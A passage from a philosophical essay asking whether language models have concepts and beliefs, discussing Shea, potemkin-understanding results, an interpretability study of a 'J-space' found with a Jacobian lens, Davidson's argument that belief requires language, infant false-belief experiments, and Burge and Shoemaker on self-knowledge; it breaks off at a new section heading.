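Honeybees show why recombination might not be enough. A returning forager's dance indicates the direction and distance of food, and any direction can go with any distance. But the bee dances because it has found food. As far as we know, it doesn't otherwise think about what food there might be to the north. Similarly, a car's collision system may be able to represent many kinds of obstacle at many distances, but only while its sensors are detecting one. Neither could use these states to plan for a situation that hasn't arisen.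 Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, notes that most research on concepts is about how people sort things put in front of them, and considers it just as important that people can think through what to do without a current stimulus.

This requirement is awkward to apply to language models. Everything a model computes is a response to some text, so no model can meet the requirement if any input counts as a stimulus. If only the thing a concept refers to counts, a model meets it almost trivially, because a text about the Eiffel Tower isn't the Eiffel Tower. It seems more useful to ask how closely the text a model is processing determines which concepts are active.

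Quilty-Dunn rejects stimulus independence as a condition on concepts. On this view, concepts are representations of a certain kind, and having them requires no particular mental ability. Quilty-Dunn argues from experiments that our perception of objects already involves concepts, and that these develop before a creature can use them in inference. If so, a young child could have a concept that she can't yet reason with. The disagreement is partly about the word "concept", which Quilty-Dunn uses for a kind of representation and Camp uses for something that explains flexible thinking.

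### Concepts as parts of deliberate thought

Shea holds that concepts are the recombinable elements of deliberate, conscious thoughts, the kind we have when we think something through. Sorting things into categories isn't enough for having a concept. For example, English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l", but they can do so without any representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thinking.

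In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) describes thinking with concepts as taking place in a shared workspace or "playground", where a thinker can hold several pieces of information at once and relate them to each other. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella may have to weigh a dry forecast against a sky that looks like rain. A concept gives her access to stored information, such as what she knows about rain, and is also a component she can reason with. Neuroscientists often use the idea of a workspace to explain consciousness, but Shea uses it without assuming that explanation and allows that some workspaces may not be conscious.

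This account excludes some sophisticated states. A rat navigates using a map of places in its hippocampus, and Shea thinks the computations on such a map may not involve concepts. The small transformer trained on the Mess3 source also fails the test. Its belief states are accurate, but it uses them only to predict symbols.

Large language models are a harder case. In a reply to the philosopher Sarah Fisher in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that they seem to lack much of what human thinking draws on, such as representations of movement and perhaps of value. But Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined with more or fewer requirements. A minimal definition would require only the ability to combine representations for any purpose, and would include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. A richer one would add working memory,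 a playground, control of attention and some monitoring of one's own thinking. The richer definition is closer to what the LessWrong commenter wanted, but Shea doesn't insist on it. We should say which abilities we mean by "concept" and what those abilities explain.

Shea even allows that the elements of human deliberation may not be freely recombinable. If so, we would have been wrong about what concepts are like, but we would still have them.

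### Right definitions and wrong uses

If a model's concepts are usable in any thought, the model should be able to apply any concept it can define. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with 7 models and 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had them classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. A model's "potemkin rate" is the share of these questions it gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The paper reports high rates for every model and in every subject tested. In its examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o explains a concept correctly and then fails to use it.

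We often test people with a few questions and assume that those who answer correctly can do the rest. The results suggest that this assumption was unsafe for these models. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, similarly says that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

The failures look like cases where a state is available for one kind of thought but not for another, which the generality constraint is meant to rule out. But some may have other causes, just as a person can know exactly what a sonnet is and be unable to write one. Mistakes in classification are harder to explain this way, because the model only has to say whether an example fits. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may have lower potemkin rates. Even a model that passed might use one internal state to define a concept and an unrelated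 one to apply it, and we would have to examine the states to find out.

### Finding the states a model is ready to talk about

The most direct evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), an Anthropic study, mostly of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and a small shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether language models have anything that works like this. They took no position on whether models have experiences.

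Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes a model ready to output. A very small change to one token's activation at some layer passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at that token and later ones. For changes this small, the shift is proportional to the change, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe it. The table lists how much each number in the final activation moves when we change each number in the earlier one.

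In a single text, this table mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with the particular use it is making of the word there. To separate them, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the tables over many token positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by J, which stands in for all the remaining layers, and then do what the model does at its own final step:

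lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

In this formula, norm rescales the vector, W is the model's own matrix for turning a final activation into token scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

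The lens also gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance across activations at every layer.

To test whether the model uses a concept in the J-space, the researchers exchange it for another. Suppose an activation contains the "Spanish" direction with a strength of 5 and the "French" direction with a strength of 1. They swap the two strengths:

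new activation = old activation − 4 × Spanish direction + 4 × French direction

Everything else in the activation stays as it was.

### One state and many uses

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages. They then swapped the passage's language for another in the activations for the question about it. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages.

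So the model had information about the language in at least two forms. It used the form in the J-space to answer many kinds of questions, but didn't need that form to write Spanish. "Spanish" ranked high in the lens in every task, even those where the swap made no difference.

The researchers also tested a version of the line-length example. While the model continued a text, breaking lines at about the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model output "46", or "65" after the swap. When they asked for the number's first letter, it output "F", or "S" after the swap. The same information was available at first for one routine prediction, and then for reasoning when a question required it. This is very nearly the middle position's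 distinction between a useful state and a concept.

Another experiment comes closer to testing the generality constraint. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for different facts about one thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. They made the same swap, such as France to China, for every prompt. If the model uses one concept of France for all these questions, all the answers should change to the right ones for China, and in this example they did. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the right new answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

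A success rate between 40% and 53% falls far short of the requirement that a concept be usable in any thought. But chance would produce very few such successes, and some of the failures may be due to the lens. The model may have a concept of seven that doesn't line up with the direction for the word "seven".

The swaps also work on the steps of an inference that the model doesn't write out. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the prompt about webs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps of this kind succeeded in 70% of 50 trials with Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model first uses the concept of a spider and then works out the number of legs, rather than that the direction for "spider" already contains a bit of "8" and the swap changes the answer directly.

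Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They used another method to find directions for such intermediate concepts, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, changed it in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the swap from affecting the J-space downstream.

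### Removing the workspace

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging the sentiment or grammar of a sentence, and finding an answer in a given text. It did much worse at analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions, falling below the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the directions from enough layers.

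The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. Presumably, it could store intermediate results in the text instead of keeping them in its activations. This difference matters for models trained to reason in writing.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a division between flexible and automatic processing. This risks being circular, because they also suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. It isn't obvious in advance that performance should drop on trivia questions but not on exam questions, and they admit that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. The experiments with Spanish and line lengths are more convincing because they compare different uses of the same information.

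There is also evidence about stimulus independence. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence correctly throughout, so the text it is writing doesn't fully determine which concepts are active. But the model was following an instruction to think about these things, so this still falls short of the idle wondering that the bee seems to lack.

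### What a list of words leaves out

The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token. Prompt injection, the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, shows up as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to recognise that they belong together. A concept with no short name may not show up at all.

A more serious limit for the generality constraint is that the lens lists concepts without showing how they fit together. "Anji loves Bryce" and "Bryce loves Anji" could produce the same list, although Evans's constraint is about exactly this kind of difference. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and think it plausible that the contents of the model's workspace have more structure than the lens can reveal. Models can usually identify who loves whom in a simple sentence, so they must encode the difference somewhere. But these experiments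 don't show whether they do so by using the same concept of Anji in both roles.

Anthropic published three invited responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long suggest that the model's real workspace might contain one representation for a dog that does something and another for a dog that something happens to. If these had nothing in common, the model could understand both "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" without reusing one concept of a dog. If they shared a part, the arrangement would be closer to what Evans had in mind.

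### How far the evidence goes

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people might take the study to support. They consider the evidence strong for the weakest claim, that some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control which representations enter it and what they affect. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace as global workspace theory describes it, which would also require separate specialised modules that all receive the stream's contents.

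They aren't convinced that there is a single stream. The researchers found that later parts of the network amplify J-space directions much more than random ones, and that some attention heads are particularly good at copying these directions from one token to another. But the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so we should expect them to be influential even if each works through a separate mechanism. The heads might also relay only fragments of the J-space. The doubt about a single stream matters for the generality constraint because concepts that work through separate mechanisms may not combine freely.

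Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but declines to judge whether it resembles a global workspace. Nanda also explains why training might produce such a memory. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which will be needed. Many parts of the network may have to write or read "basketball", so it is efficient for them all to use the same direction, much as programmers agree on a standard format for data. A shared direction has no such advantage for information that only one part of the network uses, which would explain why the line count normally stays outside the J-space. The explanation also suggests that training a model on prediction alone can favour general-purpose concepts if the predictions are varied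 enough.

With two other researchers, Nanda repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download. Nanda says that the core claims held up, but the detailed results were mixed. Swaps shifted which item the model named in the expected direction, but only weakly, and the translation experiments worked. In questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so there was no clear sign that the model used that concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose directions are closely related. Tests with rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. The replication supports the claim that some such working memory exists outside Anthropic's models, but it adds little to the evidence about silent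 reasoning.

### Availability and self-monitoring

The remaining response is by Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They distinguish two abilities that are easy to confuse. *Global availability* means that a system can select a piece of information and use it flexibly, for example in reasoning or in a report. *Self-monitoring* means that it can gather information about itself and use it in reasoning, as when a person notices a mistake or realises that she doesn't know something. They regard both as conditions for consciousness, but whether or not they are right, the distinction is useful for thinking about concepts. The middle position requires something like global availability, while the LessWrong commenter also required self-monitoring.

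In their reading, a language model can have one of the two abilities without the other. A base model, which has had only the first stage of training, already has and uses a J-space, but shows no clear signs of self-monitoring. The second stage adds the assistant's point of view. When a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the trained assistant's J-space contains "unsafe" and "dangerous" while it is still reading the message, whereas the base model's contains words like "pain" and "now".

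Some of the words that appear after the second stage seem to concern the model's own behaviour. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" often appear when the model is playing a character. When the researchers began the model's answer with an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared, although the model went on to argue for that option 88% of the time. When they told the model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence, the concept still appeared, usually with words of annoyance or failure. "Damn" appeared in 82% of these trials, compared with 30% for the base model, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93%, compared with 17%. Neither appeared when they told the model to think about the concept.

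Nanda and colleagues found something similar in Qwen, where Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally pointed out the pun, but when they steered it away from these tokens, it recommended eggs for breakfast. They call this result preliminary.

These are at most traces of self-monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that the failure to suppress a thought causes the "damn". The instruction alone might cause it, since people often fail when told not to think about something, and a model could have learned this from its training text. The "damn" also doesn't identify which of the model's states has gone wrong. Dehaene and Naccache recommend testing whether the J-space also represents how confident the model is and where its knowledge ends. Such representations would be much closer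 to beliefs about its own beliefs.

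## The view that understanding requires beliefs about one's own beliefs

The LessWrong commenter held that nothing understands without self-awareness, but gave no argument. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued for a similar claim in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and at greater length in *Rational Animals* (1982). He held that a creature needs the concept of belief to believe anything, and needs language to have that concept. If he is right, an internal state that accurately tracks a bridge or a hidden source is a belief only when the system can also think about beliefs.

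### The dog and the oak tree

Davidson begins with a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

But the oak is also the oldest tree in view. Does the dog think that the cat climbed the oldest tree in view? A person could believe that the cat climbed the oak without believing this, or the reverse, and we could find out by asking her. It is hard even to make sense of the question for the dog. To think of something as a tree, the dog would also need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, and we have no idea how to tell whether it has them.

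Davidson admits that this shows only that there probably can't be much thought without language, and that we often have no better way to predict what animals do than to attribute beliefs to them. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain how one moves than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and they would be wrong. The missile moves as it does because the people who built it had the relevant desires and beliefs.

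### The coin in the pocket

The main argument is meant to explain what language adds. It has five steps:

1. Anyone who has beliefs must be open to surprise about some things.
2. To be surprised is to become aware of a contrast between what one believed and what one now believes, and so to believe that the earlier belief was false.
3. This is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief.
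4. The concept of belief is the concept of a state that can be true or false, so anyone who has it also has the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what she believes.
5. Only a creature that communicates in language can have that idea.

Davidson illustrates the second step with a coin. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, and then I empty the pocket and find nothing. If I only lose the belief, I am not surprised. I might be startled, as one is by a loud noise, but surprise requires me to notice that I was wrong. Davidson claims that nobody could have the large stock of beliefs that any single belief requires without sometimes being surprised in this way, though he doesn't insist that every case of surprise is like this.

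The earlier essay reaches the same conclusion without appealing to surprise. Davidson argues there that to believe something, one has to understand that one could be mistaken, and that we get the contrast between truth and error only from interpreting what other people say. Suppose Smith says "It's raining" on several rainy mornings, and I conclude that this is what the words mean. One dry morning she says it when a neighbour's sprinkler is hitting her window. I conclude that she has a false belief, not that the words have changed their meaning. According to Davidson, we need the concept of belief to explain such differences between what a speaker holds true and what is true.

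Davidson supports the last step with an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could tell what direction an object was in, but often not how far away it was. She would have to take bearings from two places to work out the distance. Similarly, two creatures that respond to the same object and talk to each other about it can get the idea of how things are, as opposed to how they seem to one of them. Davidson calls this "triangulation" and admits he doesn't know how to prove that it is the only way to get the idea.

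### Changing one's mind without noticing

The unproven last step matters a great deal for animals. For language models, it matters more whether belief really requires surprise.

The predictor discussed earlier watches a source with two hidden states, A and B. When a 0 follows a 1, it lowers its credence in A, but nothing in the calculation represents the earlier estimate as mistaken. Davidson would say, correctly, that this isn't surprise. But it isn't obvious why a believer has to be capable of anything more. Davidson thinks it is perhaps clear that having a belief entails the possibility of surprise. I think it is clear only that a belief must be open to change, and the coin example itself distinguishes changing a belief from being surprised.

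Davidson's other reason is that beliefs can be correct or incorrect. But that doesn't show that the believer has to know this. An animal's heartbeat, for example, can be irregular even if the animal has no concept of a heartbeat.

A defender could reply that a mistake has to count as a mistake for the thinker, and not just for someone watching. In a later essay, which Couto (2022) quotes, Davidson argues that correcting a creature's behaviour doesn't teach it that the behaviour was incorrect. Toilet training a dog is like repairing a bathtub so that it no longer overflows. The training of a language model is a good example. After each prediction, the training algorithm computes a quantity called surprisal:

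surprisal = −log₂ P(the token that actually came next)

If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the surprisal is about 0.15 bits, and if it gave it 0.001, about 10 bits. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce surprisal. This improves the model, but the model needn't have any idea that it was wrong. So Davidson is right that correction alone doesn't produce a grasp of error. But the dispute is about whether a state can be a belief without that grasp, and the bathtub example doesn't help settle that.

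Other critics have found this part of the argument weak. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) thinks Davidson's arguments about the dog partly clarify how far thought requires language, but he finds the argument from the concept of belief unconvincing. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) describes Davidson's defence of that argument as too compressed.

Couto defends Davidson by proposing a milder reading, on which animals may think but we can never confirm that they do. This fits some of Davidson's later remarks about evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with *Rational Animals*, which states that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language. Couto also quotes Davidson calling an argument in *Thought and Talk* merely a proposal that we need not accept. But Davidson was describing an earlier suggestion in the essay, that having a thought is being disposed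 to utter certain sentences, not his main argument. Couto notes, with better support, that Davidson later stopped relying on surprise and appealed directly to the concept of belief.

### Three meanings of "concept of belief"

Roskies (2015) gives the most detailed reply in *Davidson on Believers*, arguing that "concept of belief" could mean three things and that the argument fails on all three readings.

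In the most demanding sense, someone has the concept of belief only if she can pass a false-belief test. In the usual version, a child watches a character put some chocolate in a cupboard and leave the room. Someone moves the chocolate, and the experimenter asks the child where the character will look for it. Most developmental psychologists think children can't pass until they are about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and Roskies finds it hard to deny that they have beliefs. If so, belief doesn't require the concept of belief in this sense. Some psychologists think infants can pass a suitable test before they can talk. If they are right, the concept doesn't require language, so Davidson's argument fails whichever view of children is right.

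In the least demanding sense, having the concept of belief means being able to distinguish how things are from how one takes them to be. Roskies thinks Davidson had this sense in mind, since he treats surprise as the mark of having the concept. But infants seem capable of surprise. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen and then put a second toy there. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. Roskies suggests that, to be surprised, an infant only needs to compare an image of what should be behind the screen with what she sees, and to trust what she sees over the image.

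Davidson could answer that such an infant is only startled. A robot vacuum cleaner compares an expectation with an observation, and goes by the observation, when it bumps into a chair that isn't on its map. I doubt this is enough for the awareness of having been wrong that the coin example describes. But if it is, the concept of belief is so easy to have that requiring it excludes very little.

The intermediate meaning is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself or others without necessarily understanding that they can be false. Roskies finds no clear reason why a believer should have to be able to attribute mental states to itself. It seems that one must be able to have beliefs before one can have beliefs about them. Some animals seem to attribute mental states to others without language. In an experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, low-ranking chimpanzees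 tended to go for food that a dominant chimpanzee couldn't see. Roskies concedes that this shows sensitivity to what another animal sees or knows, not to a false belief, and that the evidence is least secure on this meaning.

Roskies concludes that the argument seems convincing because we shift from one meaning to another. A believer plausibly needs some modest ability to tell appearance from reality, and a rich concept of belief plausibly requires language. But these claims are about different abilities, so together they don't show that belief requires language.

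### The infant experiment and its replications

Roskies relies on a 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon as evidence that infants understand false beliefs. They tested 15-month-olds without asking them anything. The infants watched an actor leave a toy in one of two hiding places. In some trials, the toy moved to the other place while she was away, so she had a false belief about where it was. When she came back, she reached into one of the places, and the researchers measured how long the infants looked.

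*Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* reports that infants looked longer when an actor searched for a toy where it now was than when she searched where she had left it. If infants look longer at what surprises them, these infants expected her to act on her false belief about the toy's location.

*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) describes several simpler explanations. An infant might follow a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something", which doesn't mention beliefs. Or she might "register" what the actor has seen, keeping track of it in a limited way without being able to connect it with the actor's other mental states.

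Further experiments on infants support both sides. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, had one character tell another that her ball was now in the cup. The infants then looked longer if the second character reached for the box where she had left the ball, as if they expected her to have changed her mind. This is harder to explain by a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. But Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, replaced the actor with a new one who knew nothing about the toy. The 16-month-olds attributed the first actor's belief to her too, so they weren't treating it as one person's belief.

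*Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025), a study of infants' pupils, suggests that nine-month-olds expect an object to be where another person believes it is, even though the infants saw it move. By 18 months, infants expect it to be where it really is. The younger infants appear to be influenced by the other person's view without contrasting it with their own. Davidson thought belief required this contrast.

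Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, lists several failed attempts to repeat the 2005 experiment and similar ones, and describes toddlers' understanding of false beliefs as "fragile at best". The largest later studies used another method, which measures where a child looks before the actor moves. Two of the original authors worked on *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, which tested 160 two-year-olds. Only about half of the children looked at the correct place even when they didn't have to take the actor's belief into account, so the method may not work.

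Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, then tried an easier test in many laboratories, with Baillargeon among the authors. They tested whether people, judged by where they looked, anticipated different actions from someone who knows where an object is and someone who doesn't. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. Neither study repeats the 2005 experiment, so neither refutes it. But McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, review a decade of such joint studies and raise the more general doubt that researchers can rarely tell whether an infant who looks longer at something is surprised, interested, confused or just prefers it. This doubt also applies to Wynn's experiment with the toys.

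All this weakens Roskies's argument less than it might seem. Infants who understood false beliefs before they could talk would be a counterexample to the claim that the concept of belief requires language. Without evidence of such infants, we return to the older view that children acquire the concept at about four. But then two- and three-year-olds who talk about balls and beds are a counterexample to the claim that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, at least on the demanding meaning. The second claim is the one that matters for language models.

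### Sensitivity without the concept

Another way to resist Davidson is to hold that a creature can deal with beliefs without having any concept of them. *Awareness of Belief* (Butterfill, 2001) attributes this view to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom being aware of someone's beliefs means being sensitive to them in a range of practical ways. For example, an animal that deceives a rival shows in practice that it appreciates a difference between what it believes and what the rival believes.

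Butterfill thinks Dennett and Davidson are describing two different abilities. A *mindreader* knows how people form beliefs and how those beliefs lead them to act. If Molly has heard rain on the roof, a mindreader expects her to take an umbrella. An *interpreter* also understands that Molly's belief is a reason to take one because of its content, which is that an umbrella will keep her dry. Only the interpreter has to understand what it is for a belief to be true or false.

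Butterfill compares this to using a map. Someone might be good at finding her way with maps, and might notice that some get her where she wants to go and others don't, without knowing why or understanding that maps represent the city. In the same way, a mindreader can take account of differences between people's beliefs without understanding that one of two conflicting beliefs must be false.

Dealing successfully with beliefs, even false ones, therefore doesn't require the concept of belief Davidson had in mind. This helps explain how infants and chimpanzees could do what they seem to do. But it also makes passing a false-belief test weaker evidence that a child or a language model has the full concept.

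### Davidson and language models

Davidson's language requirement excludes animals, as he intended, but it doesn't obviously exclude language models. He held that linguistic communication is enough to show that a creature grasps the difference between what someone believes and what is true. So if language models really communicate, his argument implies that they have the concept of belief, which removes an objection to their having beliefs.

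A follower of Davidson could deny that they communicate. Triangulation requires two creatures that respond to each other and to the same object, and a model trained only on text has encountered objects only through what people wrote about them. Another objection is that a model's sentences about Paris may be right because the people who wrote its training text knew where Paris is, much as the missile flies towards the aeroplane because of what its builders wanted.

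But Davidson preferred to explain the missile's behaviour through its builders because that explanation doesn't credit the missile with the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have. This objection is much weaker for a system that can answer questions on almost any subject and work on a program for hours. When a model and a user examine the same code and correct each other's claims about it, their exchange at least resembles triangulation.

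So for models, the question is mostly whether they have the concept of belief. They can discuss false beliefs fluently, and researchers have given them many versions of the false-belief test. But those tests are usually about other people's beliefs, while the coin example is about one's own. A model could be good at working out what a character in a story wrongly believes and still never apply the concept to itself.

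### Must the second belief be understood too?

If understanding always required a belief about one's belief, there would be a regress. To understand that Paris is in France, a system would need this series:

- I believe that Paris is in France.
- I believe that I believe that Paris is in France.
- I believe that I believe that I believe that Paris is in France.

Each line on the list is a belief, so if the system has to understand each one, it also needs the next, and no finite mind could have them all. If the system can instead have the first belief on the list without understanding it, then a belief can function in a mind without being understood, and we need a reason why the plain belief that Paris is in France can't do the same.

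Davidson gives the best answer. He denies that whenever we think something, we must also be aware of thinking it. A thinker needs the concept of belief and some beliefs about beliefs. This general ability is enough for the whole series, because she can apply the concept to any of her beliefs when there is a reason to, including her beliefs about beliefs. Similarly, someone who knows how to add one can add it to any number without first counting to infinity.

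This stops the regress, but Roskies's point about order remains. It seems that a creature would need beliefs to acquire the concept of belief, and would need the concept to have beliefs. Davidson can reply that the two develop together as a child learns to talk. This is possible even though each requires the other, just as buying and selling require each other and began together.

But Davidson's answer to the regress allows most of a thinker's beliefs to be entirely unreflective. When she understands that the biscuits are in the tin, she needn't have any belief about that belief, so her understanding on this occasion must consist in something else, presumably in how the belief relates to her other beliefs about biscuits and tins. The LessWrong commenter wanted a system to understand why it has the belief it is using. Davidson's answer doesn't require this. It places a requirement only on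 the thinker as a whole, and that requirement depends on the doubtful argument from surprise.

### Burge on critical reasoning

Some philosophers have made more modest claims. In "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge" (1996), Tyler Burge argues that critical reasoning requires beliefs about one's own beliefs. In ordinary reasoning, one belief leads to another. A critical reasoner also recognises her reasons as reasons and can check, weigh and criticise them.

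Suppose Anna believes that the last train leaves at 23:10 and that the station closes at 22:30. She notices that these can't both be right if passengers need the station to board. Many statements conflict without requiring anything of her, but she has to respond to this conflict because she believes both statements. She considers why she believes each, and remembers that the train time comes from an old timetable. So she gives up that belief, or at least holds it less firmly.

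On Burge's view, Anna has to think about her beliefs as her own to do this, and her judgements about what she believes have to be reasonable. If they were guesses, using them to review her beliefs wouldn't make her more rational.

In a reply published alongside Burge's paper, Christopher Peacocke pointed out that we can do a lot of this without thinking about our beliefs. Anna could think, "The timetable is old, so it doesn't show that the train leaves at 23:10." That thought is about evidence and what it supports, not anyone's state of mind. Peacocke seems right about this case. Second-order beliefs are harder to avoid when the fault is in the thinker. If Anna knows that she tends to remember departure times as later than they are, she can correct for this only by considering what she believes and how she came to believe it.

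If Burge's argument is sound, one valuable kind of reasoning requires second-order beliefs. Burge doesn't think that all belief or understanding requires them, and his argument doesn't show that it does. He allows that animals and young children reason, but without appreciating their reasons as reasons.

Lacking second-order beliefs would limit a language model by making it hard for the model to allow for its own tendency to make certain mistakes. Correcting its written reasoning doesn't show that a model has second-order beliefs, because it could be checking the text for mistakes as it would check anyone's argument.

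### Shoemaker on self-blindness

Sydney Shoemaker asked whether a rational creature could have the concept of belief but be blind to its own beliefs. In "On Knowing One's Own Mind" (1988), he imagines such a person, George, who can learn about his own beliefs only in the way he learns about other people's, by observing speech and behavior.

Shoemaker argues that George could not exist. Suppose George believes that it is raining. Since he is intelligent, he can see that he could not sensibly say, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though both halves could be true. This is Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. George can also work out that he should say yes to "Do you believe that it is raining?" whenever he would say yes to "Is it raining?" He will therefore talk about his beliefs just as the rest of us do, and his other behaviour will fit what he says,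 so nothing would show him to be self-blind. Shoemaker concludes that if a creature is rational enough and has the right concepts, having a belief gives it the ability to know about that belief, without any extra inner sense.

One could object that George might only be using a trick, in which he looks at the weather and then puts "I believe that" in front of his answer. Shoemaker would probably reply that if the trick works for every belief, and George also uses the results when he plans and reconsiders, it is no longer clear what he lacks. I find this reply fairly convincing for a person, but less so for a language model, which could have learned the trick from human writing without using the results for anything else.

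Shoemaker's argument also applies only to rational creatures, and a model whose answers change with the wording of the question may not be rational enough. If the argument is sound, a model that can't tell what it believes, and so fails to report it, must lack full rationality, the concept of belief, or both.

The argument starts from a creature that already has the concept of belief, so it doesn't show that every believer needs that concept. It would support the LessWrong commenter only if combined with Davidson's argument. If belief required the concept of belief, and having that concept gave any rational creature self-knowledge, then every rational believer would be able to know its own beliefs. But Davidson didn't establish that belief requires the concept of belief.

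### Understanding without insight

We can also test the commenter's claim directly by looking for understanding without self-awareness. People often know how to do things with little insight into how they do them. Fluent English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but most can't state the rule. An experienced doctor may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill but struggle to explain how they could tell.

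These examples count against the idea that one must know why one has a belief. They don't show that second-order beliefs are unnecessary, because the doctor knows that she thinks the patient is ill. She may also know how often such impressions have been right. Someone could also say that she has skill but not understanding, since she can't explain her judgement.

But to understand it, she would need to know that grey skin and fast breathing can be signs of a failing circulation, and why. These are facts about patients. If she learned instead that her impression came from a particular part of her visual system, she would know more about herself but no more about the illness. Similarly, an engineer who understands why a bridge stands up knows about loads and supports, and needs no view about her own beliefs. When we ask whether someone understands a subject, we usually want to know whether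 she can see how its parts depend on each other and can answer new questions about it.

The claim that nothing understands without self-awareness therefore seems too strong. Second-order beliefs are part of understanding oneself, and they help a thinker find and correct mistakes on any subject. A system without them could still understand bridges, but it would be worse at knowing when to doubt its beliefs about bridges.

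## What follows from the difference in type between a belief and a belief about it

The LessWrong commenter says that equating a belief with a belief about it is a type error. This charge comes from programming and doesn't depend on anything in Davidson, so to assess it we need to know what programmers mean by "type" and "quotation".

### Numbers and expressions

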